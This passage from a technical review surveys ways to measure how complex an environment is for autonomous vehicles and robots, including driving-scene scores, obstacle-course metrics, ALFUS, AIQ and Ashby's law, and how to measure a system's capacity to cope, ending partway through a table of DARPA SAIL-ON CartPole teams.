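Here β is a scale factor, V is the car's speed, and x and z are a road user's distances from the car along two axes. The type value ranges from 0.7 for a pedestrian to 1 for a large vehicle, and the occlusion value ranges from 0 for a road user in full view to 1 for one that is more than 80% hidden.

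The score captures many familiar hazards, but because it multiplies its factors, a single zero makes the whole score zero. A school crossing full of children scores zero on a bright, dry day with no obstacles, and so does an empty road in a blizzard at night. If the distances are in metres, the distance term also gives more weight to a lorry 200 metres straight ahead (f = 0.5) than to a pedestrian three metres ahead and three metres to the side (f = 0.05). The score isn't fully intrinsic to the environment either, because it includes the car's own speed, so the same street scores lower when the car slows down.

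For a longer stretch of driving, Liu and colleagues add a term for change. If a factor has n levels and moves from level u to level v between successive frames with probability p(u, v), the term is

−Σ (|u − v|/(n − 1)) × p(u, v) × ln p(u, v).

When the measure includes change, a factor that never changes adds nothing, and sudden changes of light in a tunnel add more than equally frequent gradual ones. Liu and colleagues applied the measure with and without change to 9,916 frames of real driving, divided into 519 one-minute units. Motorways dominated the most complex fifth when the measure left out change, largely because cars drive fast there, but city streets did when it was included, which fits most people's intuition better.

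To test whether the score predicted performance, they sorted the 519 units into four equal-sized groups by complexity and ran an object detector, YOLOv5, on each. Accuracy and confidence generally declined from the simplest group to the most complex, though the two middle groups had similar results. This is some evidence for the score, but they give no correlation coefficient and tested only one detector and no planning software. Fog, darkness and occlusion also make objects harder to see almost by definition, so the result doesn't show that the formula combines them well. *Traffic Risk Environment Impact Analysis and Complexity Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* offers even weaker evidence for an earlier score, comparing the calculated values with how complex the scenes in a driving video appeared.

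Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) later adapted this measure to planning in *What Did I Learn?*. They averaged the three components instead of multiplying them, so a single zero no longer makes the whole score zero. They then calculated a system's competence in a scene as coverage × (1 − complexity), where coverage depends on how often similar scenes occurred in the training data. They trained a trajectory planner on drives in Singapore and tested it in Boston. Higher competence went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only between −0.09 and −0.10, so competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. Braat and colleagues suggest that their description of the scenes may have left out things that affect the planner. They didn't test complexity separately from coverage, so either could be responsible for the weak correlations.

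### Scores for obstacle courses

Moving through a field of obstacles is a narrower problem, and measures of it have done better. Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, introduced BARN, a benchmark of 300 simulated courses for wheeled robots. They filled between 15% and 30% of a 30 × 30 grid at random, smoothed the result into more natural shapes and planned a path across it. They then calculated five metrics, averaging the first four along the path:

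| Metric | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to closest obstacle | Distance from the robot's position to the nearest obstacle | Open space on the other side |
| Average visibility | Mean free distance along eight rays | The narrowness of a long tunnel |
| Dispersion | Number of changes between blocked and open around 16 rays | Whether an opening leads anywhere |
| Characteristic dimension | Free length along the tightest of eight axes | One narrow gap on a long, open path |
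| Tortuosity | Length of the path divided by the straight-line distance | Whether the path has one wide bend or many sharp ones |

Perille and colleagues ran a simulated robot through each course ten times, five times with each of two standard planners, for 3,000 trials in all. One planner, DWA, samples possible speeds and turns and picks the best. The other, E-Band, bends an initial path away from obstacles like an elastic band. The robot took about 3.3 seconds per metre on average, with a 30-second penalty for a failed trial. They then trained a small neural network to predict the time per metre from the five metrics. Its loss was 0.10, which they equate with an error of half a second on a five-metre path.

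The more convincing test used a real robot and five new courses made of cardboard boxes. Over 50 trials, measured time rose with predicted time along a line with a slope of 0.96, where 1 would be ideal. Five courses are very few, though, and a slope doesn't show how widely the trials scattered around the line. The slope also differed between planners, at 1.17 for DWA and 0.74 for E-Band, so the same increase in the score added about 1.6 times as much time for DWA as for E-Band.

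Even these scores depend partly on the system. The metrics allow for the robot's width, and the network learned its weights from two particular planners. The order of difficulty might differ for a robot with other strengths. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) describes a possible example from the third competition based on BARN. The winning team completed all ten trials on the first two courses and failed all five on the third, which was extremely difficult. Another team completed three trials on the third course but did poorly on the first two. A software bug may explain those failures, so this is only weak evidence.

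Drone researchers have proposed related measures. *AvoidBench* (2023) uses *traversability*, the average distance that a drone can fly in a straight line before it hits something. It rejects obstacle density, the share of the area that obstacles occupy, because density doesn't account for the drone's size. *FlightBench* (2024) adds measures of how much obstacles block the view and how sharply the path turns.

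None of these measures allows for obstacles that move. In *Evaluating Dynamic Environment Difficulty for Obstacle Avoidance Benchmarking*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested several measures on 540 simulated maps that varied in the number, size and speed of their obstacles, using a range of planners and over 1.5 million trials. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the planners' success rates, where 1 means that the measure puts the maps in the right order of difficulty. The correlation was only 0.50 for obstacle density and 0.51 for traversability. Among maps with the same obstacle speed, the correlation for density rose to between 0.76 and 0.79, so much of its weakness came from leaving out speed.

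Their own measure, *survivability*, reached 0.93. To calculate it, they imagine a robot standing still at each of N points on the map and average the time tᵢ until something hits it, up to a limit:

Survivability = (1/N) × Σ min(tᵢ, T_max).

This is the best result for any measure here, and survivability takes nothing about the robot into account except its size. The result held fairly well on 120 further maps where obstacles differed in speed or size, or avoided one another. But the simulation was flat, all the obstacles were discs, and the robots had perfect sensors and control, so the main risks were collisions and getting stuck. Survivability works because it measures almost exactly this danger. It could not have predicted a planning failure such as the underwater vehicle's.

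## How can complexity be measured relative to a system?

A complexity score based only on the environment can't be right for every system. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, a NIST report on unmanned vehicles, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) point out that a large vehicle crosses a ditch more easily than a small one, while the small one crosses a narrow bridge more easily. If the ditch is too wide for the small vehicle and the bridge is too narrow for the large one, a scale that ranks either obstacle as more complex than the other will mislead the developer of one of the vehicles.

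A measure of extrinsic complexity has to include something about the system. Researchers have tried basing such measures on the choices open to the system, the size of its program, how far ahead it must look while learning, and how much of its attention the task takes up.

### Perception, planning and adaptation

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, lists five sources of what he calls autonomic complexity, the difficulty specific to building autonomous systems. They fall into three groups:

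- **Perception.** Sensor data may be ambiguous, noisy or too plentiful to process in time, and the system may be unable to observe or control parts of its surroundings.
- **Planning.** The system has to choose goals that are compatible with one another, then find a plan that achieves them.
- **Adaptation.** The surroundings change in ways that nobody predicted, for example through moving objects, failures or attacks.

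Sifakis argues that a chess-playing robot faces only the planning demands, because it can see the whole board and nothing on it is ambiguous. A driverless car also faces the other demands. This helps explain why chess can be hard even though its environment is so small. It also places the underwater vehicle's problem in planning, since the bounding boxes reduced the demand on perception but left the planner largely unchanged.

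The same place can make different demands on different systems. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of vehicles that combine sensor readings with pre-recorded maps of the road infrastructure. A car with such a map has less to work out at a junction than a car without one. But if roadworks have changed the junction, the car with the map has to detect that the map is wrong. The paper treats this kind of adaptation, where a system recognises gaps in its knowledge and acts to fill them, as the most challenging.

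Sifakis's division helps diagnose a failure, but it has no units. If one environment demands more perception, more planning and more adaptation than another, it is clearly more complex. But a foggy, empty road demands more perception than a chess tournament and much less planning, so ranking them would require weights that Sifakis doesn't supply.

### The solution ratio

Environmental complexity is one of three axes in ALFUS, a framework for describing how autonomously an unmanned vehicle can operate. Huang and colleagues propose to measure it mainly with a *solution ratio*:

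solution ratio = possible choices ÷ correct choices,

where a correct choice is one that meets the objectives of the task. If a robot can take eight headings and two of them are safe, the ratio is 8/2 = 4. In the middle of a flat, open field every heading is correct, which gives 1. If no choice is correct the ratio is infinite, and if the robot is incapacitated and has no choices at all it is 0/0, which is undefined.

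The ratio of possible choices to correct ones combines the surroundings, the task and the system in one number. A ratio of 4 means that a random choice has a one in four chance of being correct. But the ratio depends on what the person measuring it counts as a separate choice. Suppose a robot's only way out is a gap that spans 10 degrees. If the robot has eight headings, 45 degrees apart, at most one fits in the gap, so the ratio is either 8 or infinity, depending on which way the robot faces. With 360 headings, about ten fit in the gap and the ratio is about 36.

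A series of decisions is harder to score. Huang and colleagues write that the score for a whole mission would be "cumulative", but they give no formula. Adding the ratios and multiplying them are both reasonable, but they give very different scores. For ten decisions with a ratio of 4 each, adding gives 40, which is the average number of random tries a robot needs if it can undo each mistake, as in a maze where it can step back. Multiplying gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, which is the average number of attempts it needs if any mistake sends it back to the start.

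The ratio can also fail to reflect what makes a place hard to navigate. Huang and colleagues compare a railway with a tunnel formed by rubble. Each has only one way forward, which is the correct one, so both score 1. They therefore add a separate level of difficulty with five grades, from open space to a passage "beyond the UMS's physical capability" (UMS stands for unmanned system). The second-hardest grade covers minimal clearance, such as a bridge about 5% wider than the vehicle.

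This repair makes the measure's dependence on the vehicle more explicit. A bridge two metres wide is too narrow for a vehicle 2.1 metres wide, leaves minimal clearance for one of 1.9 metres and is easy for one of half a metre. The measure depended on the vehicle even before the repair, because the robot's width affects which choices are correct. If eight gaps lead out of a room, a narrow robot that fits through four of them has a ratio of 2, while a wider robot that fits through only two has a ratio of 4. Huang and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the approach "generic, system independent".

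They had previously tried to list every attribute of environments, and their report keeps nine categories from that attempt, including weather, urban surroundings and electromagnetic interference. They acknowledge that this approach may depend too much on the system. Clay, for instance, may be easy to cross until heavy rain makes it almost impassable for a light vehicle that steers by skidding. They describe obstacle density as the number of obstacles that a vehicle can detect, track and avoid in a square kilometre, which is a property of the vehicle rather than the ground. They published no formulas for these attributes and left the scale for the solution ratio "to be defined".

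### What the share of successful sequences measures

Doctor and colleagues measure sparsity in CartPole by the share of action sequences that succeed, which is much like the reciprocal of a solution ratio. The shares are 0.117 in two dimensions and 0.054 in three, which give solution ratios of about 8.5 and 18.5 for a whole game. By this measure, the third dimension makes the game about twice as hard.

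They estimated these shares with a simplified model. They first found how many pushes in the same direction the cart could take before the pole fell, which was 9.37 in two dimensions and 10.6 in three. They then treated each push as a step towards or away from this limit, and used random sampling to estimate the share of sequences that stay within it for 200 steps.

In the two-dimensional model, a very short rule always wins: if the last push took the cart towards the limit, push the other way. The same rule works in three dimensions if the program applies it to each direction separately. The share of successful sequences is therefore only the chance that a random sequence succeeds, which may have little to do with how hard it is to find or store a good rule. This share also depends on the length of the game. Doubling the game to 400 steps would cut the two-dimensional share to roughly 1%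 without changing the winning rule.

### The smallest agent that can do the task

An alternative is to measure the rule itself. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) defines the complexity of an environment and its task by the size of the smallest agent that can cope with them, where an agent is any program that chooses actions or answers.

The definition takes two steps. First, fix a level of performance V between 0 and 1. Of all the agents that reach V in an environment μ, take the one with the shortest possible description, and call the length of that description MDL(V, μ), for "minimum description length". Second, since no single level of performance is obviously the right one, add up the lengths over all levels:

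C(μ) = ∫₀¹ MDL(V, μ) dV.

An invented example shows what the integral does. Suppose only three agents matter, and their best scores are as follows:

| Size of agent | Best score in a yard | Best score in a street |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kilobytes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 kilobytes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 20 kilobytes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the yard, the 2-kilobyte agent is enough for the first 0.5 of the scale, the 6-kilobyte agent is enough for the next 0.4, and only the last 0.1 needs the 20-kilobyte agent. The yard's complexity is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.4 kilobytes. The street's is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.2 kilobytes. A perfect score needs 20 kilobytes in both environments, so a developer who looked only at perfect scores would conclude that they were equally complex.

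Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure excludes detail irrelevant to the task, such as the colours of the randomly tiled floor. The colours would count only if the robot had to recite them from memory, in which case a perfect agent would need all million bits. The ideal version takes the minimum over all possible agents, so it depends only on the environment and the task, not on any particular system.

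However, this measure counts only the length of the agent's program, not its computing time. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, if it had far longer than the age of the universe. Chess would therefore score low, even though no real machine can play it that way.

### Entropy and random networks

The shortest description of an arbitrary program is uncomputable for the same reason Kolmogorov complexity is, so Pereyda and Holder use two approximations.

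One measure is entropy, which replaces the length of the agent with the amount of information in the environment. For a set of images, it averages the entropy of small neighbourhoods of pixels, adds log₂ of the number of classes and sums over the images. The published calculation adds 3.32 bits for a set with 100 classes, but that is the figure for ten classes, and it should be 6.64. Because this measure leaves out the agent, it is intrinsic, and it serves mostly as a comparison in the experiments.

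The other is *Monte Carlo Cross Performance*, or MCCP, which searches for small agents by random sampling:

1. Generate neural networks with random numbers of layers and nodes.
2. Train each one for a fixed time or until it stops improving, and record its score.
3. Divide the range of scores into thirty bands and keep the smallest network in each.
4. Fill empty bands by averaging their neighbours or extending a straight line.
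5. Take the area under the resulting curve of size against score.

A network's size in memory stands in for its description length, on the assumption that similar networks compress about equally well.

Pereyda and Holder describe the network sizes they find as a practical lower bound, but these sizes are an upper bound on the true minimum. Random sampling may miss a smaller network that would have done just as well, and training may not achieve the best performance a small network is capable of. For example, when they varied gravity in CartPole, two points at a gravity of 300 were much too high because the only high-scoring network they had found was unnecessarily large.

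They tested whether MCCP responds sensibly to changes whose effect on difficulty they thought they knew:

| Change | MCCP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| More classes of photograph, from 10 to 100 | Rises, then flattens | Not compared |
| Stronger pushes in CartPole, from 1 to 20 | Rises | Not compared |
| Stronger gravity in CartPole, from 180 to 360 | Rises | Falls |
| More noise in images of handwritten digits | Rises | Rises, then flattens |
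| Extra copies of the same digit images | Stays constant | Rises in proportion |

The last row is the most convincing because the right answer was clear in advance. Copying images gives a network nothing new to learn, so the complexity should stay the same. The gravity result is also useful because earlier work had found that performance dropped when gravity rose above 180. MCCP moved in the right direction, while entropy moved in the wrong one. Entropy also moved in the wrong direction when Doctor and colleagues raised gravity to 250.

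Another test, Pereyda and Holder's comparison of MCCP with entropy, supports MCCP less than it seems to. The two measures agreed closely on four sets of images and on CartPole. Pereyda and Holder count this agreement in favour of MCCP, but where the measures disagree, as they do over gravity, they count that against entropy. For this comparison, they also turned CartPole into a set of images, each labelled with the action a trained agent had taken. A network that learns these labels is imitating a controller, which may be much easier than discovering how to balance the pole.

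A more serious limitation is that the score describes an environment relative to one family of agents. Pereyda and Holder warn that a bad choice of family, such as planners for a problem that suits learning, could make the results highly inaccurate. A fixed training budget also makes the score less accurate, because a task that a small network could do after long training will seem to need a large one.

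Measured complexity also depends on what the agents can sense. Pereyda and Holder scored sixteen modified versions of three-dimensional CartPole, and one of the three that stood out added objects during the game. They attribute its high score to the networks' being unaware of the new objects. Better sensors might therefore have lowered the measured complexity of the same world. They aim to combine such scores into a measure of machine intelligence, the AIQ, but so far they have tried it only on simple tasks like these.

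### Training in one world and testing in another

Doctor and colleagues report a simpler version of the smallest-agent idea. They used DQN, a standard method for training a neural network by trial and error, and counted how many layers a network needed to balance the pole for half or all of the full time. They trained each network under one value of gravity and tested it under another.

Higher scores needed more layers, especially when gravity was stronger in the test than in training. The effect was smaller when gravity was weaker in the test. Pereyda and Holder also note that an agent trained in high gravity can handle low gravity, but not the reverse.

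The complexity of a new environment relative to a system therefore depends on the environments the system has already been in, as well as on its hardware and the size of its program. This gives a developer who is about to remove a constraint a reason to train the system in harsher conditions than it is likely to meet. That won't always work, because many environments differ without one being harsher than the other, as with driving on the left and driving on the right.

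### The effective horizon

A task may be hard for a program to learn even if a small agent could do it well. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to better rewards. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proposes the *effective horizon* as a measure of how hard a task is to learn this way. It is roughly the number of steps a program must look ahead to find the best next action, if it judges what comes after those steps by playing at random.

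Suppose a game has T decisions with A possible actions at each. A simple learner tries every sequence of k actions, finishes the game at random m times after each sequence, and takes the first action of whichever sequence scored best on average. It repeats this for each of the T decisions, and every trial takes up to T steps, so the total is about

T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H at which this learner is more likely than not to find the best way to play. If random play usually scores higher after a good move than after a bad one, H is small and learning is quick. If a good move raises the score only when a long series of further good moves follows it, random play rarely reveals the move's value, and H is large.

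The paper's results for shortened versions of Atari video games show the difference this makes. The second column gives the cost of trying half of all possible action sequences, and the last gives the range for three learning algorithms:

| Game and number of decisions | Steps to try half of all sequences | Steps predicted by T² × Aᴴ | Steps the algorithms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, 10 | 18 trillion | 3,600 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
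| Q*bert, 10 | 302 million | 778,000 | 13,000 to 339,000 |
| Skiing, 10 | 295,000 | 5.9 million | 3.6 million or more |
| Q*bert, 20 | 37 quadrillion | 50 trillion | 295,000 to 17 million |

Skiing was about a thousand times harder for the algorithms than Seaquest, even though it has three actions to Seaquest's 18 and therefore far fewer possible sequences. The effective horizon explains why. The figure for Seaquest, 3,600, is 10² × 18 × 2, so looking one action ahead and playing at random twice is enough. The figure for Skiing, 5.9 million, is 10² × 3¹⁰, so the learner has to look ahead to the end.

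The formula predicts about three million times more steps for the longer version of Q*bert than even the slowest algorithm needed. It is better at ranking games by the number of steps they take than at predicting that number, and even its ranking isn't perfect. Across 155 environments and on four metrics, predictions from the effective horizon matched the performance of two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, more closely than earlier theoretical bounds did. The effective horizon could also predict the effect of giving the program more helpful rewards or a better way of exploring than random play. It is relative to the system because the same game has a shorter horizon for a program that starts with some skill.

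These environments were all deterministic (the same action in the same state always had the same result) and small enough for researchers to tabulate every state. A street or the sea has neither property. The effective horizon also predicts how hard a task is to learn, not whether a trained system will cope when its surroundings change.

### The share of a driver's resources

In driving research, the system is often a person. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, define an environment's complexity as the proportion of a driver's cognitive, perceptual and physical resources that driving safely there requires. Their *environment complexity index* runs from 0 to 1. They intend it for cars that share control with a driver, in which software would adjust the level of automation to the driver's state and the surroundings.

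This definition accounts for relevance better than a count of objects does. In an example from Halin and colleagues, several pedestrians chatting on the pavement may add less complexity than one pedestrian approaching a crossing. The definition could also help decide when a driver needs support. If a street requires 0.8 of a driver's resources and tiredness has left only 0.6 available, the driver can't manage it alone.

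However, the index has to be defined for a particular driver, because a junction that takes up most of a learner's attention may take up little of an experienced driver's. Because the scale stops at 1, it can't distinguish a street that requires all of a driver's resources from one that would require twice as much. The index also has to combine three kinds of resource into one proportion, even though a road can be physically easy but visually exhausting.

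Experiments with drivers show that the required resources are hard to observe. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) describes three supposed levels of complexity on one route: light traffic, medium traffic, and medium traffic with three construction zones. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) reports a simulator study, also with three levels, in which 29 drivers drove each level with and without a distracting task. The drivers rated safe driving as more complicated on the second and third levels than on the first, but their ratings for the second and third did not differ significantly. With so few drivers, the study could have missed a small difference. Distraction affected the ratings more than the surroundings did.

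Different measures of a driver's effort can also disagree. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) found that drivers taking over from an automated car reacted more slowly and steered less well in complex surroundings, but the mental workload they reported did not differ significantly. An index based on reaction times would have distinguished the two environments, while one based on reported workload might not have. Halin and colleagues offer no formula for choosing or combining these signals, and they write that how to compute the index accurately "remains an open question".

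## How can a system's capacity to cope be measured?

A developer who knows what an environment demands still has to measure what the system can cope with. It helps to express both in the same unit, as W. Ross Ashby did in the 1950s. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law sets a limit on what any system can achieve, but researchers have to test a particular system to find out what it does achieve. The way they summarise the results can change which system looks better.

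### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby analyses the *regulator*, the part of a system that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome within acceptable limits. For a driverless car, the disturbances might be gusts and potholes, the responses steering and braking, and the outcome the car's position in its lane. According to his *law of requisite variety*, the variety of the outcome, measured in bits, is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. If the disturbances have 20 bits of variety and the responses have 12, the outcome has at least 8.

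A regulator facing 20 bits of disturbance must handle 1,048,576 possible disturbances, as many as there are combinations of ten four-valued driving attributes. With 12 bits of response, it has only 4,096 responses, so it must use at least one of them for 256 or more disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a regulator that reacts the same way to two different disturbances gets two different outcomes, so at least 256 outcomes, or 8 bits, remain.

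*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) also gives the law in terms of entropy, which allows for some disturbances being more common than others:

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

D, R and O are the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known. Varied responses help only if they depend on the disturbance. If the regulator always reacts to a given disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero and the minimum is 20 − 12 = 8 bits. But if 4 of its 12 bits are random, the minimum rises to 20 + 4 − 12 = 12 bits.

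These minimums hold only if the disturbances are counted correctly. If a car should react to rain and sleet the same way, they count as one disturbance. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls this way of counting the key assumption behind any real application of the law. The 20 bits are therefore extrinsic, because another car might have to treat rain and sleet differently. The underwater vehicle's noisy sensors produced many readings that all needed the same response. The noise therefore added no variety in Ashby's sense, although the planner reacted as if it did.

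The calculation also leaves out buffering, which absorbs variety without any active response. *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts it as an extra term, K. If a car's suspension absorbs 3 bits of the road's roughness, the minimum falls from 8 bits to 5.

Another assumption is that the regulator can respond before the disturbance affects the outcome. Ashby contrasts a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat strikes with a water bath controlled by a thermostat, which can't respond to a cold flask until the water starts to cool. A regulator like the thermostat can never be perfect, because it would have no information to act on if the temperature stayed constant. Poor sensors and actuators also reduce a system's capacity to cope. Ashby's examples include a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen and a stuck rudder.

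*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) objects that Ashby's law ignores scale. The 8 bits that get through might be 256 positions two millimetres apart in the middle of the lane, or spread over the road and the pavement. In the first case, 12 bits of response may be enough. Somebody therefore has to specify which outcomes are acceptable before the law can be applied to success or failure. Ashby makes the same point by noting that a cat has to keep dry while a fish has to keep wet.

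The law is most useful for ruling designs out, because a regulator with too little variety is bound to fail, while one with enough may still choose the wrong responses. The variety a system supplies is also hard to measure. Ashby notes that a driver on a winding lane moves the steering wheel a great deal while the distance to the verge hardly changes. A recording of the wheel's movements would show plenty of variety, but not how much of it the lane required.

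### Contextual autonomous capability

Huang and colleagues, who proposed the solution ratio as part of ALFUS, describe a vehicle's *contextual autonomous capability* with three scores: the complexity of the missions it can perform, the complexity of the environments in which it can perform them, and its independence from human help. They include the first two because independence alone is misleading. A washing machine, for example, needs no help during a cycle but isn't highly autonomous.

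The motor industry's levels of driving automation show the same problem. TRL's *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, which concerns construction machinery, points out that an airport shuttle on one fixed route and a taxi that can go anywhere in a district can both be at level 4. The levels don't show that the taxi copes with far more.

To score a vehicle, Huang and colleagues break its mission into subtasks, rate each subtask on a set of metrics and average the ratings up to the level of the whole mission. In one example from a reconnaissance mission, a subtask has ratings of 6 and 8 with weights of 1 and 1.2, and they calculate (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2)/2 = 7.8. They divide by the number of metrics; dividing by the sum of the weights would give 7.1. With their method and the same weights, two ratings of 10 would average 11. They leave open whether the weights should add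 up to a fixed number, and for now they allow only weights of 0 or 1.

They recognise that averages can be misleading. A vehicle with poor perception can't carry out sophisticated tactics however good its tactical software is, so they suggest using the lower of the two ratings. They also doubt that one number can represent all three axes. In their example, scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence all add to 15, but the third vehicle can perform the most complex missions, though only in very simple surroundings.

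The larger problem is that many of the scales don't exist yet:

| What Huang and colleagues want to measure | Proposed scale | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Solution ratio | None | The whole scale |
| Rate of change in the environment | None, slow, medium, fast | The rates that separate the grades |
| Operator's mental workload | Low, medium, high | The limits of each grade |
| Overall level on each axis | 0 to 10 | Descriptions of levels 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 |

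They consider measuring workload by mouse clicks, by the number of screens an operator has to handle, or by how long the operator can look away, but don't choose one. They also suggest that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the vehicle has. This is a sensible way to compare environments with systems, and it keeps the axes separate, so a surplus of independence can't hide a shortage on the environmental axis, but nobody can calculate the gap without scales for the axes.

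### Human intervention and neglect tolerance

Independence is the easiest axis to measure. Huang and colleagues propose measuring it by dividing the time people spend interacting with the vehicle by the length of the mission. In their summary levels, interaction takes up 66% to 95% of the mission at level 1, 36% to 65% at level 4 and 6% to 35% at level 7, and approaches zero at level 10.

The share of an operator's time that a robot takes up does not show how urgently it needs help. If one robot needs a single three-minute intervention every hour and another needs sixty interventions of three seconds each, both take up 5% of the operator's time. The operator can leave the first robot alone for 57 minutes but has to watch the second almost constantly.

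*Neglect tolerance* captures this difference. It is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Huang and colleagues mention it as an alternative for missions where people and machines share the initiative. It also indicates how many robots one person can manage. If a robot needs two minutes of attention and can then work alone for eight, it takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so one operator can manage at most five such robots, assuming no two need help at the same time.

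Both measures depend heavily on where the system has operated. Suppose a car needs one intervention per 10,000 km on motorways and one per 100 km in cities. If it covers 90% of its distance on motorways, it needs about 10.9 interventions per 10,000 km. If the developer raises that share to 99%, the figure falls to about 2. The car seems more than five times as good, although it has not changed.

Intervention rates also depend on the supervisor. A nervous supervisor intervenes when the car would have coped, and an inattentive one misses failures. A low rate shows coping capacity only if someone has also checked what happened when the supervisor did not intervene.

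### Response curves

A *response curve* avoids the problem of mixed conditions by plotting the probability of success against difficulty. A common choice is the logistic curve:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the difficulty of the task, θ is the system's ability and a is the steepness of the curve. A system has a 50% chance of success when the difficulty equals its ability. For a = 1 and θ = 3, the chance is 88% at difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 3 and 12% at difficulty 5.

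An average score hides the shape of this curve. A second system with the same ability but a steepness of 4 has the same average on these three tasks:

| | a = 1 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at difficulty 1 | 88% | 99.97% |
| Success at difficulty 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Success at difficulty 5 | 12% | 0.03% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Greatest difficulty with at least 95% success | 0.06 | 2.26 |

The last row is a simple measure of coping capacity. For a required success rate p, rearranging the formula gives

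b = θ − (1/a) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

If the required chance of success is 95%, the second system copes with much harder tasks than the first. If a 10% chance is enough, as it might be for a cheap robot that can keep trying, the first system copes with harder tasks, up to a difficulty of 5.2 compared with 3.5 for the second.

The average also depends on the choice of tasks. The first system averages 80% on a set of nine tasks of difficulty 1 and one of difficulty 5, but 20% on a set of one task of difficulty 1 and nine of difficulty 5. Its ability is 3 in both cases, and a good fit to either set should give roughly that value.

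Fitting a curve requires a difficulty for each task. Testers can estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems passed which tasks, but the numbers are then only relative. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the order of the tasks might change with a different group of systems. Testers can instead measure difficulty separately. For obstacle courses, they could use survivability, which ranks the courses accurately without reference to any particular planner. Estimates of an AI agent's time horizon also come from fitting a logistic curve, with difficulty measured by how long a skilled person needs for each task.

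A single curve also works only if success falls steadily as difficulty rises. The BARN competition may be a counterexample, since one team completed some trials on the hardest course but did poorly on the two easier ones. For systems with different strengths, such as the large and small vehicles at the ditch and the bridge, a developer needs a curve for each kind of difficulty, or a surface over several kinds.

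### The AIQ score

Pereyda and Holder try to combine different kinds of difficulty in their Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They represent each test as a point in a space. The point's distance from the origin is the test's complexity, which they estimate from the smallest networks that can do the task. The point's direction depends on how much the test differs from the others.

One way to measure the difference between two tests is to train a network on mixtures of them, ranging from only the first to only the second. If the tests have much in common, performance on the mixtures should follow a straight line between the network's scores on the two pure tests. The area between this line and the actual performance is the *dissimilarity*. It was 0.00017 for a set of handwritten digits compared with itself, where the ideal is zero, and 0.018 for the digits compared with CIFAR-10, a set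 of small photographs.

They then multiply each test's distance from the origin by the system's score on it, between 0 and 1. The AIQ is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the resulting points and the origin. In an invented case with two completely different tests, each with a complexity of 10, the shape is a triangle and its area is ½ × 10V₁ × 10V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the system's scores:

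| System | First test | Second test | Mean score | AIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 30 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The AIQ rewards breadth, which suits a measure of coping capacity. Adding a copy of the first test would raise system B's mean to 0.87 but wouldn't change its AIQ. A developer therefore can't raise a system's AIQ by adding many similar tests that the system does well on.

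However, because the AIQ is a volume, halving every score in a space with n dimensions divides the AIQ by 2ⁿ. Pereyda and Holder tested networks of different sizes on sixteen variations of three-dimensional CartPole and found that those with one layer had an AIQ of almost zero, even though their mean score was much higher. They conclude that these networks did well only on tests that were easy or lacked diversity. But they also find that four or five dimensions account for most of this set of tests. In four dimensions, a network that scored 0.5 on every test would have only 6% of the maximum AIQ, so a low AIQ could also mean that a network was mediocre at everything.

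Dissimilarity, like complexity, depends on which networks the testers train, and Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that finding a version independent of the system remains an open problem. Because the AIQ summarises performance on a chosen set of tests, it can't show how a system will handle a change that none of them includes.

### Performance after an unannounced change

A system may perform extremely well until something changes. Pereyda and Holder cite OpenAI Five, a program that beat the best human players of the video game Dota under fixed conditions. When the public was allowed to play against it, people found simple tricks that defeated it, although human players easily adapt to such tricks.

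DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tested for this weakness directly. In the CartPole3D trials, an agent made many attempts to balance a pole, and at some point the world changed without warning. The sixteen kinds of change included a heavier cart, a longer pole, wind, and balls that flew towards the tip of the pole. Each came in easy, medium and hard versions. Outside teams designed their agents without knowing what the changes would be. An agent's performance on each attempt was the fraction of 200 time steps for which it kept the pole up.

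Four teams entered agents that adapted in different ways:

| Team | How its agent notices a change | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Australian National University | Its performance drops | Adjusts the actions that the underlying agent chooses |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Outcomes differ from the plan's predictions | Repairs its model of the world |
| University of Colorado at Colorado Springs | Measurements are statistical outliers | Looks two steps ahead instead of one and avoids balls that seem to attack |
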